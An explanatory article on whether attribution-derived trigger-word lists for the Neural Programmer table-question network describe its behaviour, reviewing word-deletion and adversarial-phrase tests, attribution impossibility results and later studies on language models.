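Some entries that look wrong are side effects of the four-step program. For example, "after" is on the list for `last`. To answer "who came right after turkey?", the network selects Turkey's row, moves down one with `next`, applies `last` and prints the nation. Only one row remains before `last` is applied, so the operator just fills a step. But because "after" leads to the whole sequence, it is credited with `last` too. "Before" probably reached the list for `first` in the same way, since `select`, `prev`, `first`, `print` is a common program for questions about what came before something.

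The list for ≥ may contain an error. "At" and "least" belong there, but "more", "than" and "over" should map to >, which excludes the number itself. The operator > has no list. If the network uses ≥ for "more than 10 goals", it will wrongly include a player who scored exactly 10, though the error would go unnoticed on tables without such a player.

"Many" is on six of the 12 lists (`count`, `prev`, `next`, ≥, `select` and `reset`). A word that contributes to six operators can't determine any of them alone, which is one reason a list of triggers falls short of a set of rules. The list for `select` contains "many", "how", "number", "or", "total", "after", "before", "only" and the table-match marker. But in *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning*, Mudrakarta explains that no single word stands out when the network chooses `select` at the first step, so it makes little sense to speak of a top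 word.

### Selections that never reach the lists

An operator that matches the one in the table's default program gets no attribution, so the words in the question can't count as triggers for it. Mudrakarta and colleagues report that on average 36.9% of the operators the network selects match the default.

The effect is uneven. The paper's supplement gives the default programs for 320 validation tables, 198 of which have `max` at the third step. If a question about one of those 198 tables contains "highest" and the network selects `max` at that step, "highest" gets no credit. This may partly explain why the list for `max` has only two words and omits "highest", which Dhamdhere and colleagues' hand-written parser linked to ordering. A developer who copied the list might therefore underestimate what the network had learned about `max`.

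The `print` operator comes last in 317 of the 320 default programs, so it hardly ever counts as a departure, and its list contains only the marker for a table match. The `reset` operator always comes first in the default program. Its triggers, which include "last", "least" and "first", must therefore come from later steps, where `reset` replaces another default such as `prev`. In those cases the words may only switch off an operation that the question doesn't need.

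The same exclusion can match a word to the wrong operator. For "tell me the number of stations tv azteca owns", the network ends its program with `select` and `count`. "Number" should lead to `count`, but this is one of the few tables whose default program already ends in `count`, so *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning* shows an attribution of zero for "number" at that step. The word's only nonzero attribution, 0.32, is for `select`.

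## Do the lists predict how the network behaves?

A list of triggers describes the network well if a reader can use it to predict what the network will do with a new question. For example, "not" is on the list for `next`, so adding "not" to a question might change the program even if the meaning stays the same. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested such predictions by editing the validation questions or their tables and running the Neural Programmer on the edited versions without retraining it. Its accuracy on the unedited questions was 33.5%.

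### Keeping only a handful of words

If the network relies on only a few words, it should stay accurate when the others are deleted. Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often each received the highest attribution in a question. They deleted all but the top few from every validation question, then measured accuracy as they added more words back. In an example from their slides, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many".

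Five entries ("many", "number", "after", "total" and the marker for a table match) were enough for the network to keep more than half of its accuracy, answering at least about 17% of the questions correctly. Mudrakarta and colleagues call this overstability, meaning that the network's output stays the same even though the question has changed so much that the output should change too.

The mix of questions partly explains this apparent weakness. The program patterns in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* show that almost half of the correct answers came from programs that just count rows or print the rows that `select` has picked. "Many", "number" and "total" trigger `count`, and the match marker triggers both `select` and `print`. These four entries therefore cover both kinds of program, and "after" covers some of the programs that move to a neighbouring row.

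The network also had more input than five words, because it kept its column priors and, with them, the original question's matches. Suppose "tell me the number of stations tv azteca owns" is cut to "number" and a match marker. If the network still has the match with the TV Azteca rows, counting those rows is a sensible response to the shortened question.

A second experiment in the same paper shows why an empty question is an important control. Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the test on a network that answers questions about photographs, and it kept more than half of its accuracy with a single word, "color". But it kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words, because it could guess from the picture, so "color" may have added very little. The Neural Programmer can also guess. Given a medal table and an empty question, it often prints the nation with the highest total, which is the right answer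 if the deleted question was "Which country won the most medals?"

Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report a comparison with five words chosen another way. A word can only rank highly if it occurs in many questions, so the five most common words that carry some meaning might have worked about as well. The test shows that the network can work with very few words, but it is weak evidence that attributions are needed to find them.

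### Adding phrases built from triggers

In the next test, Mudrakarta and colleagues put triggers that are irrelevant to their operators into phrases that don't change a question's meaning, such as "in not a lot of words". They attached each phrase to the start or end of every validation question. For a better control than in the previous test, they did the same with two phrases made of words that receive low attributions in all questions.

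| Phrase | Words on the trigger lists | Accuracy with phrase at start | Accuracy with phrase at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | not, of | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | the, same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | not, many | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | or | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | none | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | none | 31.2% | 29.5% |

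Each of the four phrases with triggers lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and neither control lowers it by more than 4. Someone with only the lists could therefore have separated the harmful phrases from the nearly harmless ones. They might also have guessed that "one way or another", which has only one trigger, would do the least damage of the four, though four phrases are too few to establish a pattern.

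The lists would not have helped predict the effect of a phrase's position, because they don't record where words appear in the question. All six phrases do more damage at the end of the question than at the start. For example, "in not a lot of words" causes a drop of 23.5 points at the end, compared with 12.9 at the start. This is probably because the last words have had less chance to fade from the LSTM's summary of the question.

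The best-known figure from the test is the combined one: 3.3% for the four trigger phrases, compared with 27.1% for the controls. Mudrakarta and colleagues label it a "union" without defining the term. But 3.3% is well below the worst result for any single phrase, so they presumably count a question as correct only if the network answers it correctly with every phrase in turn. In symbols,

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

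where $N$ is the number of questions and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the network answers question $i$ correctly with phrase $j$ attached, and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure makes the minimum 0. Suppose a network answers every question correctly until someone adds a phrase, and each of three phrases breaks a different third of its answers. Its accuracy is 67% with any one phrase, but its combined accuracy is zero.

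The 3.3% is the accuracy against an opponent who can try all four trigger phrases on each question and needs only one to work, not the accuracy for a user who happens to write one of them. Adding a phrase can lower this score but never raise it, so comparing four trigger phrases with two controls is uneven. Mudrakarta and colleagues also report 5.6% for the first two trigger phrases alone, which is still more than 21 points below the score for the two controls.

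The trigger phrases are also longer than the controls, at four to six words compared with two or three, and extra length alone might reduce the network's accuracy. The results for photographs suggest that length isn't the main cause, though they come from a different network. The trigger "in not many words" reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, while the control "answer this for me", also four words long, reduced it only to 49.8%.

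Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote the phrases by hand and call them their "strongest attacks" in the abstract. If they also tried weaker phrases, the average phrase with triggers does less damage than the table suggests. They could have settled both this and the question of length by using a program to assemble random phrases of the same lengths, some from triggers and some from other words.

### Deleting words that carry little meaning

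People often leave small words out of search queries. A user might enter "top ethnicity" instead of "what ethnicity is at the top?", and a good parser should treat the two alike. Mudrakarta and colleagues compiled a list of 56 such stop words, including "the", "is", "of", "show" and "me". They avoided the standard lists because those contain words like "after", which is essential to a question such as "who ranked right after turkey?"

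Deleting the stop words lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%, so the network lost about 15% of its correct answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words only from questions that the network had originally answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise. If the network would have answered a few of the other questions correctly without their stop words, deleting stop words from every question would have lowered accuracy somewhat less.

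This shows that the network depends on words it should be able to ignore, but it is a poor test of the trigger lists. Only five of the 56 stop words appear on any of the lists: "the", "of", "had", "chart" and "only". Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted all 56 at once, so the damage could come from those five, as the lists predict, or from the other 51. Deleting the two groups separately would show which. If deleting the 51 had a large effect, the lists would be missing many words that influence the network.

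### Programs that come from the table

Sometimes the network's choice of operators has little to do with the question. The clearest evidence is the default program, which the network returns when the question is empty. Mudrakarta and colleagues collected the default programs for the validation tables and used integrated gradients to attribute the selections to column names. These are the two most common programs and their influential column names, leaving out the symbol for unknown words, which appears for both.

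| Default program | Number of tables | Most frequent influential column names | Kind of table, as Mudrakarta and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | date, position, points, name, competition, notes, no, year, venue | sports |
| reset, prev, max, print | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold, silver, nation, name, date, no | medal tallies |

Together they account for 177 of the 320 tables. They differ only in `prev`. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the network learned this step from medal tables that end with a row of totals, which `prev` removes.

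The habit can cause errors because the selector has the column names but not the contents of the cells. It can't distinguish a medal table with a totals row from one without, so it may drop the last row from both. The network should therefore be prone to errors on medal tables without totals when the answer is in the last row. Anyone could check this prediction, which comes from the column names and could not have come from any list of question words.

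Mudrakarta and colleagues take the 36.9% of selected operators that match the default as a sign that the network relies heavily on the table. The figure probably overstates this reliance, since the default operator can also be the one the question needs. Nearly all default programs end in `print`, and so do about 69% of the programs that produce correct answers in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*. If that share holds for all questions, the fourth step alone accounts for about 17 of the 36.9 points. Some of the rest must come from the first step, where the default is always `reset` and short programs often begin with `reset` as padding.

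A researcher could test how much the network relies on the table by keeping the question fixed and changing the column names. If renaming the columns without altering their meaning changed the network's program for "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the table would be the cause.

### Changing the tables

Attributions can also reveal a suspicious program, such as the one that uses `first` for the gold-medal question. To find out how often the network was right through this kind of luck, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on Pasupat and Liang's altered tables. Accuracy fell to 23%, a loss of almost a third of the correct answers.

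Mudrakarta and colleagues call this a row-reordering attack, but drawing new cells for each column separately also breaks the links between columns. A nation can end up with another nation's gold medals and a third nation's total. A program that answered a question about gold medals from the total column would often be right on the original table and wrong on the altered one, even though it didn't depend on the order of the rows. The drop to 23% therefore combines several ways a program can get the right answer by luck.

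Some of the drop may come from flaws in the test data. Some crowd workers made mistakes when they supplied answers for the altered tables, and others faced impossible data, such as a person who died before being born. Even a perfect parser would therefore lose some accuracy. However, sorted columns stayed sorted, which makes the drop smaller by protecting many of the programs that take the top row. Nobody has measured either effect for this network.

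A separate group, Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018), found a similar amount of luck using a different method. In *Adversarial TableQA*, they trained a version of the Neural Programmer on questions about baseball statistics, with a record of the cells each answer should come from. The network answered 32.4% of the questions correctly but selected the right set of cells for only 22.9%, so at least 29% of its correct answers must have come from the wrong cells.

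Cho and colleagues also edited the data by hand, without using attributions. Many of the correct answers were 0, which a wrong program can easily produce by accident, so they changed table values irrelevant to the answer for 12% of the test questions. Accuracy fell only to 31.2%. For 70% of the questions, they changed the operation, for instance from a maximum to a sum, and updated the answer to match. Accuracy was then 32.0%.

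These falls are far smaller than those caused by the trigger phrases, which suggests that attributions help a tester find weak points. But the comparison is loose, because neither edit added irrelevant words to a question, and the change to the table values affected only 12% of the questions, so it could not have caused a fall of more than 12 points.

### Are the edited questions too strange?

A sceptic could object that hardly anyone would type "which nation earned the most gold medals if its all the same", and that such a phrase may never have appeared in the network's training data. The network's failure might then reflect how it handles unfamiliar wording in general and provide little evidence about particular triggers.

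Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their attacks "may seem unrealistic" but argue that they expose weaknesses that affect users of such a product. They consider a network unsafe to rely on if it gives too little weight to the important words in a question. They also note that real search queries often lack stop words, and suggest retraining the network on artificial examples of such queries.

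This is convincing for the stop words, because the edited questions resemble what people type, but less so for the added phrases. It also does not show whether the lists predict the network's behavior, since a weakness can matter to users even if the lists describe it incorrectly.

The control phrases are better evidence against the sceptic's view. "Which nation earned the most gold medals do you know" is hardly normal English either, yet adding "do you know" to the end of a question lowers the score by only 4 points, while adding "if its all the same" lowers it by almost 15. If strangeness alone explained the drops, they should have been similar. The controls are less useful at the start of a question, because "do you know which nation earned the most gold medals" is ordinary English.

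### Which operator does the network choose instead?

All of these tests measure accuracy, which shows that an edit spoiled an answer but not how. The trigger lists are more specific, because they link words to particular operators. "Not" is on the lists for `next`, `last` and `min`. If those entries are right, adding "in not a lot of words" should make the network select these three operators more often. Mudrakarta and colleagues report the fall in accuracy but not the network's programs for the edited questions. If "not" had led to `count` instead, accuracy might have fallen just as far. The phrase test is therefore good evidence that the listed words influence the network, but much weaker evidence that each word is on the right list.

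Two of their own examples show the difference. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggers `next`, and deleting it changes the operator and makes the answer wrong. But the published list for `next` doesn't include "at", which appears only under `prev` and ≥. Someone working from the lists would have known that "at" was a risky word and would still have predicted the wrong operator. (Nor is "at" among the 56 stop words that they deleted, so this example can't be part of the drop to 28.5%.)

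In the other example, from the slides of Mudrakarta and colleagues, the network kept `max` but switched from the total column to bronze when "most medals" was changed to "most number of medals". "Number" is a trigger for `count`, `select`, `reset` and ≥, so a reader of the lists would have expected trouble with the operator instead. The lists can't predict a switch of column because they cover only operators, and columns make up half of the network's selections. A real user could easily make the same slip, so the sceptic's objection doesn't apply to this example.

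A direct test of the lists' fidelity would use them to predict the operator at each step for a fresh set of questions, then count how often the network selected that operator. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report this figure, and neither do Cho and colleagues, who didn't use trigger lists. The default programs provide a baseline, since always predicting the table's default, regardless of the question, would correctly predict 36.9% of the operators. It is unknown how much adding the trigger lists would raise that score.

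Mudrakarta and colleagues came close to this kind of test with a different network, which answers questions about paragraphs of text. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that such networks often give a wrong answer after someone adds a distracting sentence to the paragraph. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that this trick fails when the added sentence lacks a word with a high attribution. In the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", the word "Australia" has a high attribution. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't make the network answer wrongly, but adding a similar sentence that kept "Australia" did.

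They then checked 1,000 cases in which the network had answered the original question correctly. The distracting sentence failed to fool the network in 63% of the cases where it lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, the sentences fooled the network in 508 cases, so always predicting that it would be fooled would be right about 51% of the time. Judging by these percentages, predicting each outcome from the attributions would be right about 61% of the time. This is a modest improvement, and it depends on attributions computed separately for each question, which a fixed list of words doesn't include.

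## Why is a list of important words not yet a rule?

A rule has a condition and an outcome, such as "if the question contains both 'how' and 'many', end the program with `count`". The trigger list for `count` includes "how" and "many", but a reader can't tell from it whether the network needs both words or only one. Adding "in not many words" to a question about the highest score would push the network towards `count` if "many" alone were enough, but shouldn't if both words were needed.

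### Two rules with the same attributions

A tiny network could have two inputs, one for "how" and one for "many". Each input is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and an output of 1 selects `count`. One version of the network outputs 1 only if both words are present, so it computes $x_1 x_2$. The other outputs 1 if at least one word is present, so it computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$.

| Words in the question | Output if both are needed ("and") | Output if either is enough ("or") |
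|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only "how" | 0 | 1 |
| only "many" | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Take a question with both words and an empty question as the baseline. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between them, so both inputs equal $\alpha$ at every point on the way. For "how", the gradient is $x_2$ in the "and" network and $1 - x_2$ in the "or" network, which gives the attributions

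$$\text{and: } \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{or: } \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The calculation for "many" is the same, so each word gets 0.5 in both networks. Along the way, the gradient rises from 0 to 1 in one network and falls from 1 to 0 in the other, but averaging removes this difference.

Switching to another method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable inputs equal credit wouldn't help. Completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 1, and the two words are interchangeable in both networks, so each word would still get 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

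Deleting one word settles the matter immediately. The output drops to 0 in the "and" network and stays at 1 in the "or" network.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, turned this kind of comparison into a score for pairs of inputs. With only two words, the score is

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

which is +1 for "and" and −1 for "or". Two words that contribute independently get 0. Each word also has a score for its effect on its own, which is 0 in the "and" network and 1 in the "or" network, so the three scores add up to 1 in both cases.

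In a longer question, the effect of a pair can depend on the other words, so the index averages over every subset of them. The number of subsets doubles with each extra word. "Which nation earned the most gold medals" has seven words, so it has 128 versions, which a small network can process quickly, but a prompt of 30 words has over a billion. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses a related method to extract "and" and "or" interactions from language models. To limit the number of versions, it uses only 10 words from each prompt, which still gives 1,024.

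### What the trigger lists leave out

The 12 published lists for the Neural Programmer contain 35 different words and markers, and 20 of these are on more than one list. "Many" is on six lists. "How" is on five, all of which also contain "many", so seeing "how" as well as "many" rules out only ≥ and leaves `count`, `select`, `reset`, `prev` and `next` as possible operations.

Some of the overlap between the operators' word lists is harmless, because a program has four steps and one phrase can influence several of them. "Total" and "number" are on the lists for `select`, `reset` and `count`, and the program `reset`, `reset`, `select`, `count` uses all three. But a rule has to specify when to use each operator, and the lists don't show this because they combine all four steps and leave out the operators chosen earlier.

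Words that appear on only one list seem to be better candidates for rules. "Largest" appears only under `max`, "above" only under `prev` and "below" only under `next`. However, "difference" and "between" appear only under `count`, presumably because the network has no subtraction operation and has to use another one. The rule "difference calls `count`" may describe this network correctly, but it would mislead someone who wants to understand English.

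The lists also leave out evidence against an operator, because they include only words with high attributions. In the gold-medal question, "most" had an attribution of −0.62 for `first`, so a rule for `first` may need an exception for questions that contain "most".

The lists also leave out word order. For a table of a driver's races in date order, "the last race after the first win" and "the first race after the last win" contain the same words but need different operations. The first phrase needs only `last` and `print`, as long as the driver kept racing after the first win. The second needs `select`, `last`, `next` and `print`, to find the winning rows, take the last one and move down a row. Nobody could distinguish the phrases using the lists, although the LSTM could in principle.

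Finally, a rule may need conditions on the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues found 20 different sequences of operators among the default programs for 320 tables. The default program takes a minimum on 17 tables, many of which are apparently about buildings and have columns such as height and floors. It takes the top row on 29 others, which look like player rankings. A word like "tallest" would have to change the operator on a table about buildings, but not on a table where the default is already `max`.

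### When the table has already settled the operator

The last case creates a blind spot, as the "or" function shows. Suppose the network selects `max` if the question contains "highest" or if `max` is the default for that kind of table. Let $x_1$ stand for the word and $x_2$ for the table. The baseline removes the question but keeps the table, so it is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). The output is 1 for both the baseline and the real question, so by completeness "highest" receives no attribution.

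Yet "highest" alone would make the network select `max` on other tables, where $x_2$ is 0. So whether a word gets onto the trigger list depends partly on which tables people happened to ask about.

The real network outputs a probability, so attributions may still reveal some triggers when the selected operator stays the same. Suppose `max` has a probability of 0.5 with an empty question and 0.95 with a question that contains "highest". The attributions would add up to 0.45, and much of that might belong to "highest". Mudrakarta and colleagues set all of these attributions to zero because the selected operator hasn't changed. Similarly, for questions about photographs, they left out any question where the network's top answer was the same without the question, because they considered the attributions uninformative. That is reasonable when the probability barely changes, but a rise from 0.5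 to 0.95 is informative. Keeping the attributions whenever the probability rose substantially would probably recover some of the missing triggers.

The blind spot may help to explain why `max` has so few triggers. It fits the results for `count`, which is part of the default program on just three tables and has nine triggers. But `min` has only three triggers even though it is the third step on only 21 tables, so the blind spot can't be the whole explanation. People may also express superlatives in many different ways, most of them too rare to reach the cut-off for the lists.

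### A theorem about attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit on using a model's attributions alone to infer how the model behaves near a particular input, for example whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs, both have these properties.

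Suppose a test uses the attributions to detect models whose output would fall. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a fall when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no fall when the output would rise. Both are worst cases over all models of the relevant kind. For any such test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit, so the attributions aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

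Two models with a single input can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in that input. By completeness, the attribution is the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the output is 0.2 at a baseline of 0 and 0.7 at an input of 1, so the attribution is 0.5. One model's output might rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 and keep rising. Another's might reach 0.9 halfway and be falling when it gets to 0.7. A small increase in the input then raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof also holds the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away, which can make the attribution any number.

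The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the example, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the region of interest. Second, the model class must include functions that can behave in either way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable.

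There are other ways out. An ordinary gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, one can simply run the model repeatedly with different values and see whether the output moves. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials of one feature detect a real effect with probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

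and never report an effect that isn't there. Here $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ limits how steep the function can be. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five trials are enough for 92%. Checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions are more reliable for trained networks than for the worst-case functions in the proof. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the attributions with the effect of changing the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

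None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to word deletion because it mainly concerns small changes to a continuous input. Deleting a word is a single large change. The limit shown by the two-word example is more relevant to the trigger lists, though its mathematics is much simpler.

Words that usually occur together cause a separate problem. "How" and "many" often appear together, so two networks trained on the same questions could be equally accurate while one relies more on "how" and the other more on "many". *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues that in this situation no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each network, stay the same across networks and order every pair. If the two networks rely on the words differently, a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other unless it leaves the two words unranked.

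### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody knows the true rules inside the Neural Programmer, so it is hard to tell how many of them the attributions missed. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by planting rules themselves. They worked with networks that sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and added made-up words to some of the training examples. They used three kinds of rule:

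- **Single word:** one made-up word determines the class.
- **Word in context:** a made-up word determines the class only if another special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words always appear together, and whichever comes first determines the class.

For the two-word rules, they also added one of the words to some ordinary examples without changing the class, so that neither word was a reliable sign by itself. They then checked that the networks had learned the rules by testing them on texts that all contained a planted rule. These networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing.

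The next step was to test whether each attribution method scored the planted words highest. The results below are for short film reviews. A value of 1 means the method always put the planted words at the top, and 0.5 on a two-word rule means it found half of them on average. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. BERT is a 2018 language model that processes all the words of a text together.

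| Network and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
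| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

These results are fairly encouraging for the Neural Programmer, which uses an LSTM. Mudrakarta and colleagues attributed probabilities and used padding as the baseline, whereas the table shows attributions of the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. With their setup, integrated gradients scored 0.95 on single words in short reviews, 0.83 on single words in long ones, and between 0.67 and 0.78 on the two-word rules. So the trigger lists probably contain most of the words that matter on their own but miss a fair number that matter only in combination. The comparison is rough because the Neural Programmer chooses among 15 operators at each of four steps, while these networks choose once between two classes.

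The results for BERT show that a method may perform very differently on a new network. The size of the gradient was almost perfect on BERT and poor on the LSTM, although Sundararajan and colleagues had good theoretical reasons to reject it. On BERT, changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to the mask symbol raised the score for single words from 0.29 to 0.71. Bastings and colleagues report a single training run for each network, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

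Even a method that scores perfectly in this experiment doesn't recover the rule. With the ordered pair, it highlights the same two words in every text, whichever class the network predicts, so the highlights don't show that order matters. With the word in context, it also highlights two words, but the rule there is an "and" rather than an order. Bastings and colleagues list a similar limitation, that importance scores show neither a model's logic nor the interactions between its inputs.

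### Tests on language models

More recent tests on much larger networks have had mixed results. One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. A common test deletes the words with the highest attributions and measures how much the output changes. But if either of two words is enough to produce the output, deleting one changes nothing, and a method that correctly credited both scores poorly.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in a popular variant, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. In a 20-word prompt, a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 12 words and one with an average of 0.3 keeps about six, so the first may look better just because it keeps more of the prompt. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept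 the same number of words on average, then compared the methods on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to reproduce the output, but their own method did well at finding words whose removal changes it.

Integrated gradients has been criticized, although many of the critics propose an alternative. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on large language models, because the points between the baseline and the real prompt are unlike anything in the training data, and that the scores concentrate on the first few words of the prompt. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on a hate-speech dataset, integrated gradients picked out openly toxic keywords but missed words that mattered because of their context. Masking those keywords considerably reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the classifier did rely on them.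 But a rule built from the keywords alone would lack the conditions that the context supplies.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) suggests that adding structure helps. Its method links attributions in a graph instead of reporting one row of scores. The graph beat the plain scores in all 40 comparisons, which covered two sets of questions, five attribution methods, and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The average improvement was a worthwhile 11%, but it doesn't show how accurate either version is.

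The most direct test compares attributions with the effect of an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features inside a language model, instead of for words, by changing the strength of each feature and measuring the effect on the output. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. Their correlation with its direction, meaning whether the feature pushed the output up or down, was not distinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Someone who wrote rules from the attributions would therefore have some idea of which features to mention but little idea of whether each one raises or lowers the output.

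### Attributions as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. They treat an attribution as a hypothesis about which words matter, which they test by changing those words and running the network again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test in its definition of faithfulness, which requires attribution scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance.

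Mudrakarta and colleagues edited questions in this way as an empirical check on integrated gradients, and they tested words with low attributions as well as high ones. Their network for photographs answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", and "symmetrical" had a low attribution. When they replaced it with "spherical", the answer was still "very", as the low attribution had suggested. In a larger test, they replaced the subject of each question with one of ten nouns that consistently had low attributions, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The network kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The other answers changed, so a low attribution is useful evidence that a word doesn't matter, but not a guarantee.

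The same approach can turn a trigger list into rules. For "how many", a researcher would run the network on the original question, on versions without "how" and without "many", and on a version without either, then compare the operators. These four runs are enough to tell whether the rule should join the two words with "and" or "or", and repeating them on different tables would show whether the rule needs a condition on the columns. Attributions reduce the number of combinations to try. Dhamdhere and colleagues used them this way for their interaction index, first choosing a few words with high attributions and then calculating the interactions among those words only.

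Deleting words can produce odd questions, such as "many events were in Athens, Greece?", so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also requires edited inputs to resemble the model's training data. Replacing a word with another real word, as in "which events were in Athens, Greece?", is usually safer than deleting it.

A more serious problem is that researchers will test only the hypotheses they have. If "highest" has an attribution of zero because `max` was already the table's default, the attributions give them no reason to examine it. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" would reveal its influence if the program changed from `max` to `min`, but to find such words, researchers have to try replacements throughout the question, including for words with zero attribution.

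## Can extracted synonyms improve a rule-based parser?

A developer could add the Neural Programmer's trigger lists to a hand-written parser, but would have to check every entry first. A misleading word may cause only occasional errors in the network, which also takes the rest of the question into account, but a rule triggered by that word would repeat the mistake in every question that contains it.

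### Sorting three lists by hand

The published lists for `count`, `next` and `prev` have 25 entries in total. Here is one way to sort the entries for a parser like the one Dhamdhere and colleagues built for Wikipedia tables.

| Operator | Keep | Keep with a condition | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| count | number | how, many, total, times | of, difference, between, long |
| next | next | after, below, tm_token | not, many, same, how |
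| prev | previous | before, above | many, than, how, at, most |

"Number" is a sensible word for `count`, as in "tell me the number of stations tv azteca owns", but the rule needs an exception for "Which country won the most number of medals?" because answering that question requires a maximum. The second example comes from the slides of Mudrakarta and colleagues.

The parser should match "how many" only as a whole phrase, not as separate words, and even the whole phrase doesn't always mean it should count rows. The same slides include "How many medals did India win?", with the answer 197. If the table has one row for India, counting rows gives 1. The parser should count rows only when no column already holds the number.

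The meaning of "after" depends on what follows it. In "who ranked right after turkey?", Turkey matches a row, so the parser should move down one row. If the question asks for an actor's first busy year "after 1995", the parser should compare years instead. It should also check what follows "below", "before" and "above". The list for `next` hints at the need for this check because it includes tm_token, a marker that signals a match with a table entry.

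Adding "at" as a synonym would introduce an error into the parser. The word is on the list for `prev`, and in "what ethnicity is at the top?" it led the network to select `next`. If either link became a rule, a parser given the question "who won the race at Monza?" would find the row for Monza, move to a neighbouring race and name the wrong winner.

The parser ranks interpretations mainly by how many of the question's words they account for, which would make such errors more likely. An interpretation that treats "at" as an operator accounts for one more word than the correct one, so it would tend to rank higher. Even "of" could cause errors this way.

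The synonyms "difference" and "between" would compete with a rule that already works, because Dhamdhere and colleagues' parser has a separate question type for differences, which requires a numeric column and two rows.

That leaves three entries to add as they stand and nine to add with conditions. Some of the nine would not help Dhamdhere and colleagues, because their parser already recognises "after" and "how many".

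### Has anyone measured the gain?

No published study appears to have measured whether adding trigger lists extracted from a neural network makes a hand-written parser more accurate.

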